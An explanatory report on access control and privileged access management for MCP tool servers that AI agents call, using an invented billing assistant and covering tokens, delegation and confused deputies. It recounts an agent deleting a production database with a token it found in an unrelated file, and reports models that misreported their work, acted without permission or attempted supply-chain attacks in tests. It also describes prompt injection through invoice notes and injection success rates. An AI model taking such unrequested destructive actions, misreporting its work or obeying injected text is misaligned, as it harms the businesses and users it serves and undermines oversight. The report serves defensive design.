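# Access control for tool servers that AI agents call on users' behalf

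## Tool servers, who takes part in a call, and what privileged access management does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and issues actions to carry out a user's task. It acts on anything outside the conversation by calling a tool server, a service that performs functions such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or issuing a refund, often on another system. Access control for tool servers determines which calls go ahead, on whose authority, and what record they leave.

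Organisations faced a similar problem with the people who run their computers long before agents existed. A database administrator, for example, can read, change or destroy nearly everything a company stores. Privileged access management (PAM) is the set of practices organisations use to store the credentials for powerful access and to grant, limit, monitor and withdraw that access. Only some of these practices carry over easily to tool servers, mostly because a model now writes the requests that a person used to type.

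The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is the most widely used open standard for agents to find and call tools. When the project released its current revision in July 2026, it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

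### An invented example: the billing assistant

In an invented example, a company gives an assistant to its 200 support employees. Employees type requests in plain language about customers and their bills, and the assistant, an AI agent, calls a billing tool server with five tools. `search_customer` finds a customer by name or email address. `read_invoice` returns one invoice, along with any notes or messages on it. `send_email` writes to a customer through the company's mail provider, `issue_refund` returns money through a payment processor, and `delete_account` removes a customer's record from the billing database. The first two tools only read data. A bad call to any of the other three creates problems that someone has to fix, and a sent email cannot be recalled.

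### The path of one call

Suppose that an employee, Dana, types: "Invoice 2041 was charged twice. Please refund the second charge."

Dana's sentence goes to the client, which is the software around the model. The client holds tokens and sends the model's calls to tool servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides this software into a host, which handles consent and keeps the conversation, and one client per server, but for access control they can count as one program. The client has already sent the billing server a `tools/list` request, and the server has returned the name, description and expected arguments of each tool. The client gives the model this list and the sentence.

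The model responds with a structured call to `read_invoice`, with 2041 as the argument. It has no connection of its own to the billing server: as Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, describe the design, the application around the model mediates every interaction with a data source. Until the client acts on it, the model's call is only text. The client sends the call and passes the invoice back, and the model, with two charges of $40 now in its input, writes a call to `issue_refund`. The client ought to show Dana a call like this before sending it; Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny one. What then leaves the client looks roughly like this, minus a block of required metadata:

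```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"invoice_id": "2041", "amount": 40}}}
```

The `Authorization` line carries the authority for the call, the body carries the action, and neither contains Dana's sentence. The full conversation stays on the client's side by design, so the billing server has to accept or refuse the refund without access to what Dana wrote.

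If the token and the arguments pass the billing server's checks, the server makes its own call to the payment processor. The processor is the downstream service, meaning the system behind the tool server. MCP's documents sometimes call such a system "upstream". The processor moves the money and returns a confirmation, which goes back through the server and the client to the model. The model then writes Dana a reply.

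Several credentials take part in this one refund, and no component needs all of them.

| Component | Credential it holds | Use in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Password or security key for the company's sign-in | Proves Dana's identity, before the first call |
| Authorization server | Keys for signing tokens | Issues the client's access token |
| Model | None | Writes the tool's name and arguments |
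| Client | Access token for the billing tool server | Sends it with every request |
| Billing tool server | Its own credentials for the database, mail provider and payment processor | Presents the processor's credential to the processor |
| Payment processor | None of the above | Checks the billing server's credential |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server, such as the billing server, from passing on the token it received from the client. Any token for a downstream service must be a separate one, issued by that service's own authorization server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, if a client's token also worked at the payment processor, the client could call the processor directly and bypass the billing server's rate limits and monitoring. The processor's logs could also show the wrong party as the source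 of the request, which would make any later investigation harder.

### Identity, permission and the access token

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes whether that party may do what the request would do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the difference with an airline's agents. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline knows who both agents are, but it withholds the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

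A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a request can carry. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal "the unit of accountability", which is why it matters to identify the principal correctly. Dana and the company are both principals, and so is the billing server when it logs in to the payment processor under its own account. Surapani and colleagues also treat the agent as a principal, in a hierarchy that runs from the human user through the operator, the main agent and any sub-agents down to the tool. However, they do not trust the agent to make decisions, and they want every consequential action to trace back to a human.

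An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a client presents with each request. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief's requests look legitimate to the server. Two properties of a token limit what its holder can do:

- A scope is a named permission on the token. `files:read` is a typical one, and the billing server might define `invoices:read` and `refunds:write`.
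- The audience is the one server for which the authorization server issued the token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server must reject a token with any other audience, so a token for the company's calendar server is useless at the billing server.

The authorization server may belong to a different organisation from the tool server. In the account of the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, it handles the grant and issues the token, while the tool server validates the token, checks its audience, and enforces both the scopes and its own local policy. The local policy matters more than it may appear. *Security Best Practices* lists it as a common mistake to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient by themselves. With `refunds:write`, Dana's client can request refunds in general, and the scope carries no information about whether invoice 2041 is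 due one. (How the client comes to hold a token in Dana's name, and whether it should be in Dana's name at all, is a question about whose authority the call carries.)

### Local and remote tool servers

The billing server is a remote service that all 200 employees reach over the network. Many other tool servers are local. Under the Model Context Protocol, the client launches a local server as a subprocess on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, a transport called stdio. Stdio messages have no HTTP header to carry a token, so under the protocol these servers should take their credentials from environment variables, the named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

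A remote server receives a token with every request and can check its audience, scope and expiry each time. A local server typically starts with one key and uses it for every call until it shuts down. It also runs with the client's privileges, so it can read any file the client can read unless somebody confines it. By default, the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* module for Python passes on only the environment variables that are safe to inherit, so a developer has to hand over a billing key deliberately.

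Strictly speaking, the difference lies in the transport, not the location. A server on the user's own machine can also listen over HTTP, and other processes on the machine may then be able to reach it, so *Security Best Practices* advises the server's developers to require a token or otherwise restrict the connection. Remote servers don't always require a token, because authorization is optional in MCP. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2026, reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely.

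### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A program can pass every check on its identity and still do harm on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which occurred at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected usage statistics in a file in the system directory SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

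The compiler had the right to write to that file, but the user did not. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence over SYSX, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could not give it a capability they did not have.

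Prompt injection can lead an agent into the same kind of mistake. It is text in material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and tool outputs as places where such text can appear. In the billing example, a customer's message on an invoice might order a refund for the whole year. The customer has no authority to issue refunds, but the assistant has Dana's authority, so if the model follows the message, the billing server receives a request carrying a valid token with the right scope and audience. Surapani and colleagues accordingly class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. MCP's own documents mostly use the term more narrowly, for a flaw that lets an attacker exploit a user's earlier consent to obtain a token. A server can therefore be free of that flaw and still be exposed to the confused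 deputy problem in Hardy's sense.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also set out eight design principles, two of which recur throughout the rest of this report. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation requires the system to check authority for every access to every object, even if it has already let the caller in once.

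Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The online commentary *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* describes complete mediation as the core of access control today. Both can be right, since people can skip a principle when they build systems even if it is central to the theory.

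Complete mediation of tool calls needs an enforcement point, a component that allows or refuses a call and that the model cannot bypass. The billing server can be its own enforcement point. A company with many tool servers may prefer a gateway, which is an enforcement point in front of several servers. The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` lines in Dana's request exist partly so that a gateway can decide without parsing the body. An instruction to the assistant never to refund more than $100 is not an enforcement point, because the model can fail to follow it.

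### What privileged access management was for

Much of PAM is a campaign against standing privilege, a permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. If all 200 support employees can issue refunds at any hour, the company has 200 standing refund privileges, most of them idle at any given moment and every one of them useful to a thief. When the privileged user was a human administrator, each practice had a particular harm to limit:

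- Vaulting keeps passwords and keys in an encrypted store that lends them out for each use, and it limited theft from the scripts and spreadsheets where administrators used to leave them.
- Rotation replaces credentials on a schedule or after use, and it limited how long a stolen password, or one that a former colleague remembered, went on working.
- Least privilege, as a PAM practice, gives each administrator only the permissions the job needs, and it limited the damage from one mistake or one hijacked account.
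- Just-in-time elevation grants an extra permission when a task needs it and removes it afterwards, and it limited the hours in which an intruder could find that permission ready to use.
- Approval makes a sensitive action wait for someone's consent, and it limited what a single dishonest or hurried administrator could do alone.
- Session recording keeps a log or video of what an administrator did, and it limited misuse that nobody could afterwards detect or prove.
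- Revocation withdraws access, and it limited what an administrator could still do after leaving, changing jobs or losing control of an account.

All seven largely assumed that administrators intended the commands issued in their sessions, which can no longer be assumed when a model writes the commands.

Two of the practices, approval and revocation, have clear precedents in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. Its glossary defines a "prescript", an early form of approval, as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a person can judge whether the access is needed. The paper also describes a problem with revocation that remains unsolved. When an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting that person finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off at once may ruin their work.

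## What a request no longer shows about the caller's intent

The billing server can check the token and arguments of a call to refund $40 on invoice 2041, but it can't check whether Dana wanted the refund. The same call would arrive if a customer's note on the invoice had led the model to make it, or if the model had mistaken the next month's bill for a duplicate. When a human administrator made the call, it was better evidence of intent, because the person who held the credential also chose the command. Privileged access management (PAM) came to rely on seven assumptions about the caller. All seven are less reliable when the caller is a model, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

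### Three ways a call can depart from what the user wants

Injected instructions, like the customer's note, are the best-known cause. A model can also misjudge a task without an attacker being involved, for example by misreading an invoice or responding to a small fault with a drastic repair.

Sometimes the user's own request causes the problem. Suppose Dana types "Sort out the double charges for Acme" and means only this month's. If the assistant refunds four years of double charges, every call fits the request, but the refunds go beyond what Dana wanted. A new colleague might have made the same mistake, but would more likely have asked what Dana meant.

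These causes need different remedies. Filtering out hostile text does not prevent an agent from misreading an invoice, and a more careful model can still exceed a limit that Dana never mentioned. But the resulting calls look alike at the enforcement point, which is a reason to use controls that work whatever the cause.

Human operators fail in comparable ways. They follow instructions in phishing emails, run the right command on the wrong machine when tired, and in a few cases steal on purpose, so privileged access management (PAM) never had operators who fully met its assumptions. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI now views prompt injection as similar to social engineering of employees. But a note that fools one of an assistant's 200 sessions may well fool others, because they all run the same model, whereas 200 support employees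 differ in how suspicious they are.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. No attacker was involved. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, published the next day.

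The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it hit a credential mismatch. To fix the mismatch, it chose to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The deletion required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool, and did not know that it also worked for every other operation on Railway's API, including `volumeDelete`. The agent sent that single command, and within nine seconds the production data was gone. The backups on the same volume appeared to be gone too.

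When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it matches what led to the call, so this may not be the confession Crane calls it. A rule the model quoted from its instructions is more informative. It banned destructive or irreversible git commands (git is a program for managing versions of code) unless the user explicitly requested them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, though whoever wrote the rule surely meant to prevent this sort of thing too. The model misjudged the deletion, but nobody had quite spelled out the limit either.

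Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main events but differs on token scopes. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each one gave full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. In both accounts, the token's reach surprised the people who had made it.

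The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the missing data, apparently in full, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

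The agent called Railway's API directly, using a shell command and the token it had found, instead of going through a tool server. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could reverse a deletion, and its MCP server used short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but the direct call bypassed these protections. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. A tool server's controls protect a downstream service only from agents that have no other way to reach it. If the billing assistant could run shell commands on a machine that held the payment processor's key, it could issue refunds without calling the billing server.

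### Misjudgement in developers' own tests

The PocketOS agent ran on a model from February 2026, and later models have shown related behaviour in testing. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns from internal tests (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026; summarised in CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems told the paper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it would go ahead without asking permission, and at times it turned to external tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

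The same model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, but more capable models do not always overstep. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0%. As the title suggests, outside evaluators had less reassuring results for Astra. A control that relies on the model staying within bounds may therefore become weaker or stronger with each new release, and the tool server's operator may not learn which until later.

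### How often injected instructions succeed

In a direct prompt injection attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In an indirect attack, malicious instructions reach the model through a tool, for example in a note on an invoice. Indirect attacks matter more for tool servers. Developers measure both kinds by the share of attacks that succeed.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for the three GPT-5.6 models, from an August 3, 2026 update. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find attacks automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared on July 24. ThreatCluster's *Claude Opus 5 Achieves 2% Success Rate Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the model's result on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026)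 and VentureBeat draw on earlier system cards for slightly older Claude models.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks from GPT-Red | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Indirect attacks, average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect attacks, Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | ThreatCluster |
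| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% (Opus 4.8: 2.09%) | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests differ, and even within one model family the order depends on the test. Luna did best of the GPT-5.6 models in the indirect tests above, but NeuralTrust points out that it did worst on a separate test of search and function calling, scoring 0.897 against 0.910 for Sol and 0.946 for Terra. All three scored 0.999 or better on known attacks against connectors, which link a model to outside services. A near-perfect score on attacks the developer already knows about is a poor predictor of how a model will handle other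 attacks.

The number of attempts matters as much as the setting. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the overall success rate would have passed 78.6% after about eight attempts. Reaching that rate took 200, so the attack probably succeeded early in some scenarios and failed on every attempt in others. With safeguards, the final rate was still 57.1%. An organisation should therefore ask how often an attacker can try. A customer who can write notes on invoices can try once per invoice.

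These percentages are useful for planning, but they don't give the probability of a breach, which also depends on whether anyone attacks and on what the agent can do. If the billing assistant failed at a rate of 3%, an attacker who planted instructions on 100 invoices could expect about three of them to work. That error rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but a tool that moves money needs other controls designed to handle the injected calls that will reach it.

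Prompt injection succeeds less often against recent Claude models. Opus 5's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark is less than half that of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in that model's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to prompt injection tests.

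### 1. An authenticated request expresses the principal's wish

Every token check depends on the assumption that a credential's rightful holder intends the requests they send. Vaulting, which keeps credentials away from thieves, depends on it too. The assumption roughly holds for a person at a keyboard. Dana might mistype an amount, but would rarely issue a refund unintentionally.

When a model writes the call, the request reflects the model's interpretation of what the user wants. Abdelwahab contrasts this with a person at a command line, who knows why they are running the command, whereas an agent's interpretation can drift. Railway's interface had always run whatever an authenticated caller sent, and the automated pipelines that test and release software relied on that. A developer wrote those pipelines' commands beforehand and a colleague could review them, but the agent at PocketOS composed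 its command on the spot.

Even without an AI agent, an authenticated request may not reflect what the user wanted, because a thief who phishes a password can send requests as that user. Organisations usually respond to phishing with stronger authentication, such as a security key. That does not help when a model has been misled, because the legitimate client is still sending a valid token. Authentication still establishes whose account a request came through and who must answer for it, but it is no longer good evidence of what that person wanted.

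### 2. A permission that nobody has reason to use stays unused

The PAM practice at issue here is organisations' loose enforcement of least privilege. An administrator may go ten years without using a permission to delete a database, because no task requires it and the consequences are obvious. Managers who review permissions twice a year rely on this, expecting that an excess permission will have done no harm by the time they find it.

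The PocketOS token had excess permissions of this kind. Its power to delete volumes had gone unused partly because the people who created the token did not know about it. Such ignorance is a crude safeguard with human staff, who seldom try a domain-management token on a storage volume. It did not stop the agent, which needed a token that worked, and this one did. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to turn to outside tools in OpenAI's tests also suggests that agents may use access that people would leave unused.

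People misuse permissions out of curiosity or spite, as when an employee looks up a neighbour's bill. An agent can misuse one simply because its task seems to call for it. It is safer to assume that an agent will eventually use every permission within its reach, including those attached to credentials that nobody deliberately gave it.

### 3. A stated reason for access is evidence of purpose

Just-in-time elevation and approval both require the requester to give a reason, often with a support ticket number. A person's stated reason is evidence of intent because giving a false one means lying in writing, and a colleague may ask about it.

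A model can easily produce a fluent reason for a request, and it builds that reason from the same input that produced the request. If the model requests a year's refund for a customer based on a claim in an invoice note, its justification will probably repeat that claim and include a real invoice number, even if the model isn't lying.

A demonstration in Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) shows that a model can be more willing to act on a request that sounds plausible. Okta, which sells identity and privileged access management software, had a tester use an agent to investigate a production server for a security analyst. The model reliably declined to read `/etc/shadow`, the file in which Linux stores hashed passwords. The tester also asked it to analyze a process's memory map, a record of how a running program uses memory, which an investigator might plausibly want. After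 a few attempts, the model agreed to try, but an operating system policy that did not consider the reason for a request blocked the command.

This is a single demonstration by a company with a product to sell, so it says nothing about how often models give way. Human approvers also fall for plausible stories, and con artists make a living from it. (What an approver ought to see besides the agent's own account belongs with approval.)

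### 4. Identification deters the caller

Session recording and named accounts catch misuse, but much of their value lies in deterring it. Administrators who know that the company records their sessions are less likely to misuse their access because they have a job and a reputation to protect. This deterrent has always been weak against an intruder in another country using a stolen account, or an employee who is about to leave.

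Logging does not threaten a model with punishment or the loss of a job, as it can an employee. Some models do respond to signs of observation. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a section on a model reasoning about how graders will score it. But this gives reason to doubt that good behaviour in tests will continue outside them, and it does not justify relying on logs to control an agent.

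Deterrence still works on the people who decide what to delegate and which permissions to grant, but only if the record names them. In April, the NSA (2026) and agencies from four other countries announced guidance that lists accountability among the risks of agents, because agents' opacity makes it hard to trace who was responsible. Okta makes a similar complaint about shared service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people. An investigator learns less from a log that names only "the agent" than from one that also names the analyst who started the session. Even with perfect records, Dana would answer for a refund that Dana did not choose, and fear of blame can only make Dana more careful about using the assistant at all.

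### 5. The caller works at human speed

Alerts, approval and revocation all take time. Someone has to notice the alert, understand it and withdraw the access. If the intruder is a human who stops to read each screen, there may be an hour to do this.

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but was far too late to stop it. In Okta's demonstration, it took 37 seconds to get from the analyst's browser to a secured shell on a production server, and the agent found an intruder's connection with its first command. That speed is the reason to use an agent for such work, so an organisation will not want to slow down every request.

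Speed also lets errors accumulate. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make the damage worse as it tries to repair it. The problem is older than agents, since human operators could already act faster than their supervisors could follow, using a script or a single badly aimed command. Railway addresses it by delaying deletions for 48 hours without slowing the caller. That works for deletions and could work for refunds, but email has no such delay unless someone builds one. Limiting how long access lasts and how many calls are allowed can also restrict the damage.

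### 6. One session has one purpose and one source of instructions

Privileged access management (PAM) usually grants access by the session. An administrator signs in for a stated job, receives permission for that job, and gives it up at the end, so the session recording shows one piece of work. A human administrator may read email partway through, but knows that a stranger's email is not an order from the boss, unless phishing succeeds in passing it off as one.

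In an agent's session, the user's request, tool results and text left over from earlier tasks all enter the same model, so a tool call may not reflect what the user wanted. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces part of this problem to MCP's original specification. Output from several servers mixes in the model's input with no record of which server sent it, so a result from one server can cause a call to another. Through a feature called sampling, the specification also let a server ask the client's model to complete a prompt and label that prompt as coming from the user. None of the three MCP applications examined in the paper showed people which prompts a server had written.

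Separating servers reduces successful attacks but also stops agents from completing some tasks. When Maloyan and Namiot blocked all flow of data between servers in experiments on models from 2024, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, and the share of tasks that the agents completed fell from 94.2% to 61.8%. Current models would give different rates. The conflict between security and usefulness is likely to persist, though, because many useful tasks, such as Dana's refund, which depends on what `read_invoice` returned, consist of carrying information from one system to another.

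Sessions can blur together even without an attacker. The NSA's May 2026 guide to MCP warns that long-lived or overlapping context can leak or blend between tasks. In its example, one travel assistant links a request to an earlier email about a vacation, while another treats the same request as new. If Dana handles Acme's complaint in the morning and another customer's in the afternoon in the same conversation, a permission that made sense for the first job may still be in force, and Acme's notes may still be in the model's input.

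### 7. Misuse looks unusual

Security teams review recordings and logs for unusual activity. Because people have habits, reviewers can often spot a stolen account by a login from a new country or a bulk download at three in the morning. Patient insiders have always been the exception. If an employee issues one small false refund a week, on a weekday, it looks like a legitimate refund.

An agent that follows an injected instruction resembles the patient insider because it uses its normal client, token and tool while Dana is working. At PocketOS the token was valid, and Abdelwahab compares the agent's request with one from a release pipeline, which would have received the same response. The target, a production volume, was very unusual, but Railway's interface treated it like any other volume.

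Normal behaviour is also harder to define. An agent may take different steps on two runs of the same task, and the NSA describes such variation as often outside the scope of traditional security practice. A detector that flagged every new sequence of calls would raise alarms constantly. Detection is more likely to work when the agent's job is narrow. An attempt to write to a disk is clearly abnormal for a read-only investigator, but few actions are clearly abnormal for a general assistant with 40 tools. For the billing assistant, a refund larger than the original charge would be a better warning sign than an unfamiliar order of calls.

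### Whether existing PAM tools are enough

Okta argues that governing agents' access "isn't a new problem that requires new tools". In its view, just-in-time access, session recording and least privilege matter more with agents than before, but identity has to change so that the record names both the person and the agent working for that person.

Okta's demonstration follows this design. The analyst signed in with a second factor, and the agent exchanged that sign-in for a token naming both of them. The PAM system checked the token against a policy and issued a certificate that was valid for one session and that the agent never held in readable form. The only network route to the server ran through a gateway, and the account the system had created on the server disappeared when the session ended. Seven linked log events recorded the analyst's identity from sign-in to server login. If PocketOS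 had given its agent access only in this way, and kept no other credentials within its reach, the agent would have found no long-lived token to use.

In its May guide, the NSA says that authentication, authorization and input validation remain necessary, but that agents bring risks that "established cyber defense strategies do not adequately address". It points to agents that call new tools while running, components that accept one another's output without checking it, and context from different tasks that gets mixed together. The agency does not think developers can fix these problems one at a time at the interface, and it calls for rework from protocol design through to long-term monitoring.

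The disagreement is smaller than these statements suggest. The April guidance that the NSA joined also recommends handling AI security as part of established cybersecurity. Okta concedes that crafted text can manipulate an agent, which is why it wants enforcement that ignores intent. Okta has a commercial interest, most plainly in its further claim that identity and PAM should run on one platform, as its own products do, but its main argument does not depend on that claim. An agent cannot use a permission it lacks, whatever text the model has processed, and the NSA's guide likewise recommends least privilege and sandboxes.

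Okta's position is hard to extend to the billing assistant because Okta's agent only had to read. An agent that investigates a server never needs to change it, so a policy could forbid every change, whatever anyone wanted. The billing assistant has to issue refunds, and a policy that allows them will allow both the $40 refund Dana requested and a $40 refund that came from instructions in a customer's note. Naming Dana and the agent in the token does not separate the two, since both calls would carry the same names. Existing PAM tools can cap the amount and end the access afterwards, but a control needs evidence from outside the model to tell the two refunds apart, such as a payment record showing two charges or a confirmation from Dana.

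## Deciding whose authority a call carries

When the billing server sends a refund request to the payment processor, the processor can check the credential on the request but has no access to the conversation behind it. The company therefore has to decide whose credential the request should carry before it can limit what the assistant does. In Dana's refund, the company has to make this decision twice, once for the client's request to the billing server and once for the billing server's request to the processor, and the best choice may not be the same for both.

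### Four identities for one refund

| Credential | What the downstream service can check | What its log shows | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Whether the account may issue refunds | The same account for all 200 employees | The service has no record of individual employees |
| Dana's own token, forwarded unchanged | Whether Dana may issue refunds | Dana, as if no agent took part | Never under MCP, which forbids it |
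| Delegated token naming Dana and the assistant | Whether Dana may issue refunds, and whether the assistant may do so for Dana | Both names | An agent works for a user, and users have different permissions |
| The assistant's own identity | Whether the assistant may issue refunds | The assistant | Scheduled work that no user requested |

In the example so far, the billing server has used a shared service account at the payment processor. This is often the only practical option, because the processor's customer is the company and the 200 support employees have no accounts there. But the shared account needs every permission that any employee might need. If Dana may refund up to $100 and a supervisor up to $5,000, the account has to allow $5,000, and the processor will accept a refund of that size no matter who asked for it. Only the billing server can hold Dana to $100. Like Hardy's compiler,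 it has broad authority of its own and serves users who have less, so it should check Dana's limit on every call. It should also log Dana's name next to the processor's reference number, so that an investigator can match its log to the processor's.

Forwarding Dana's own token would let the processor check Dana's permissions directly. However, the processor could not distinguish a refund Dana entered by hand from one the assistant sent, so it could not set a lower limit for the assistant. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this impersonation, meaning that the program is indistinguishable from the user within the rights the token covers.

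A delegated token identifies both the user and the agent, so the service can refuse a call if the user lacks the required permission or if the company does not let the agent use that permission. This suits most work that an agent does for a user, but it takes more effort to set up because the authorization server has to put both identities in the token and the service has to read them.

Unlike a shared account, an identity for the agent alone is used by only one program, so the company can keep its permissions narrow and switch it off without stopping anything else. It suits a nightly job that compares invoices with payments and flags duplicates. No employee asks for each run, so a log that named Dana would be wrong, though the company still needs to record who is responsible for the job. The same identity is a poor choice for Dana's own requests. If the assistant can read every invoice,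 an employee who is not allowed to open certain customers' accounts can ask the assistant what is in them.

For Dana's refund, a reasonable combination is a delegated token between the client and the billing server, and a shared account between the billing server and the processor. The billing server is then the last component that receives the requester's identity, so it has to enforce any limit that depends on it.

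### How a client obtains a token under MCP

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a person give a program access to a service without giving it a password. Suppose that Dana opens the assistant for the first time. Under the July 28, 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol sets out these steps:

1. The client sends the billing server a request without a token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and a header that gives the address of a metadata document. The header should also list the scopes that the request needs.
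2. The client fetches the document, which names the authorization server that issues tokens for the billing server. It then fetches the authorization server's own metadata, which gives the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens, and records that server's identifier, called the issuer.
3. If the client does not already have a client ID for this authorization server, it obtains one.
4. The client opens Dana's browser at the authorization server. The request includes a `resource` parameter with the billing server's address. Dana signs in and consents to the connection.
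5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and, in most cases, its issuer identifier. The client compares the identifier with the one it recorded and stops if they differ.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and again names the billing server in the `resource` parameter.
7. The client sends the token in the header of every request to the billing server, which validates it each time.

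If the header in step 1 gives no address, the client looks for the metadata at standard locations on the billing server's domain. Model Context Protocol also allows the metadata to name several authorization servers, from which the client chooses one.

There are three ways to obtain the client ID in step 3. If the client and the server already have a relationship, such as being run by the same company, a developer can register the client in advance. If they have no relationship, the client can use the address of a public document as its ID, and the authorization server reads the client's name and return addresses from that document. The third method, dynamic client registration, lets a client register itself on the spot. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates this method, with at least twelve months before removal.

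A public document is weak proof of identity for a desktop program. Such a program often receives its authorization code at `localhost`, the user's own machine, where any other program could pose as it. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires the authorization server to show the user where the code will go, and recommends an extra warning when the only destination is `localhost`.

The issuer check in step 5 guards against a mix-up attack. A client that connects to many tool servers deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. The attacker tries to get the client to send it a code that an honest authorization server issued. The client therefore compares the two identifiers character by character, and even a trailing slash counts as a difference. If the authorization server's metadata indicates that the server sends an identifier and none arrives, the client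 must reject the response. If the metadata doesn't indicate this and none arrives, the client proceeds, so the check gives no protection with servers that have not adopted it. Model Context Protocol expects a future revision to make the identifier mandatory.

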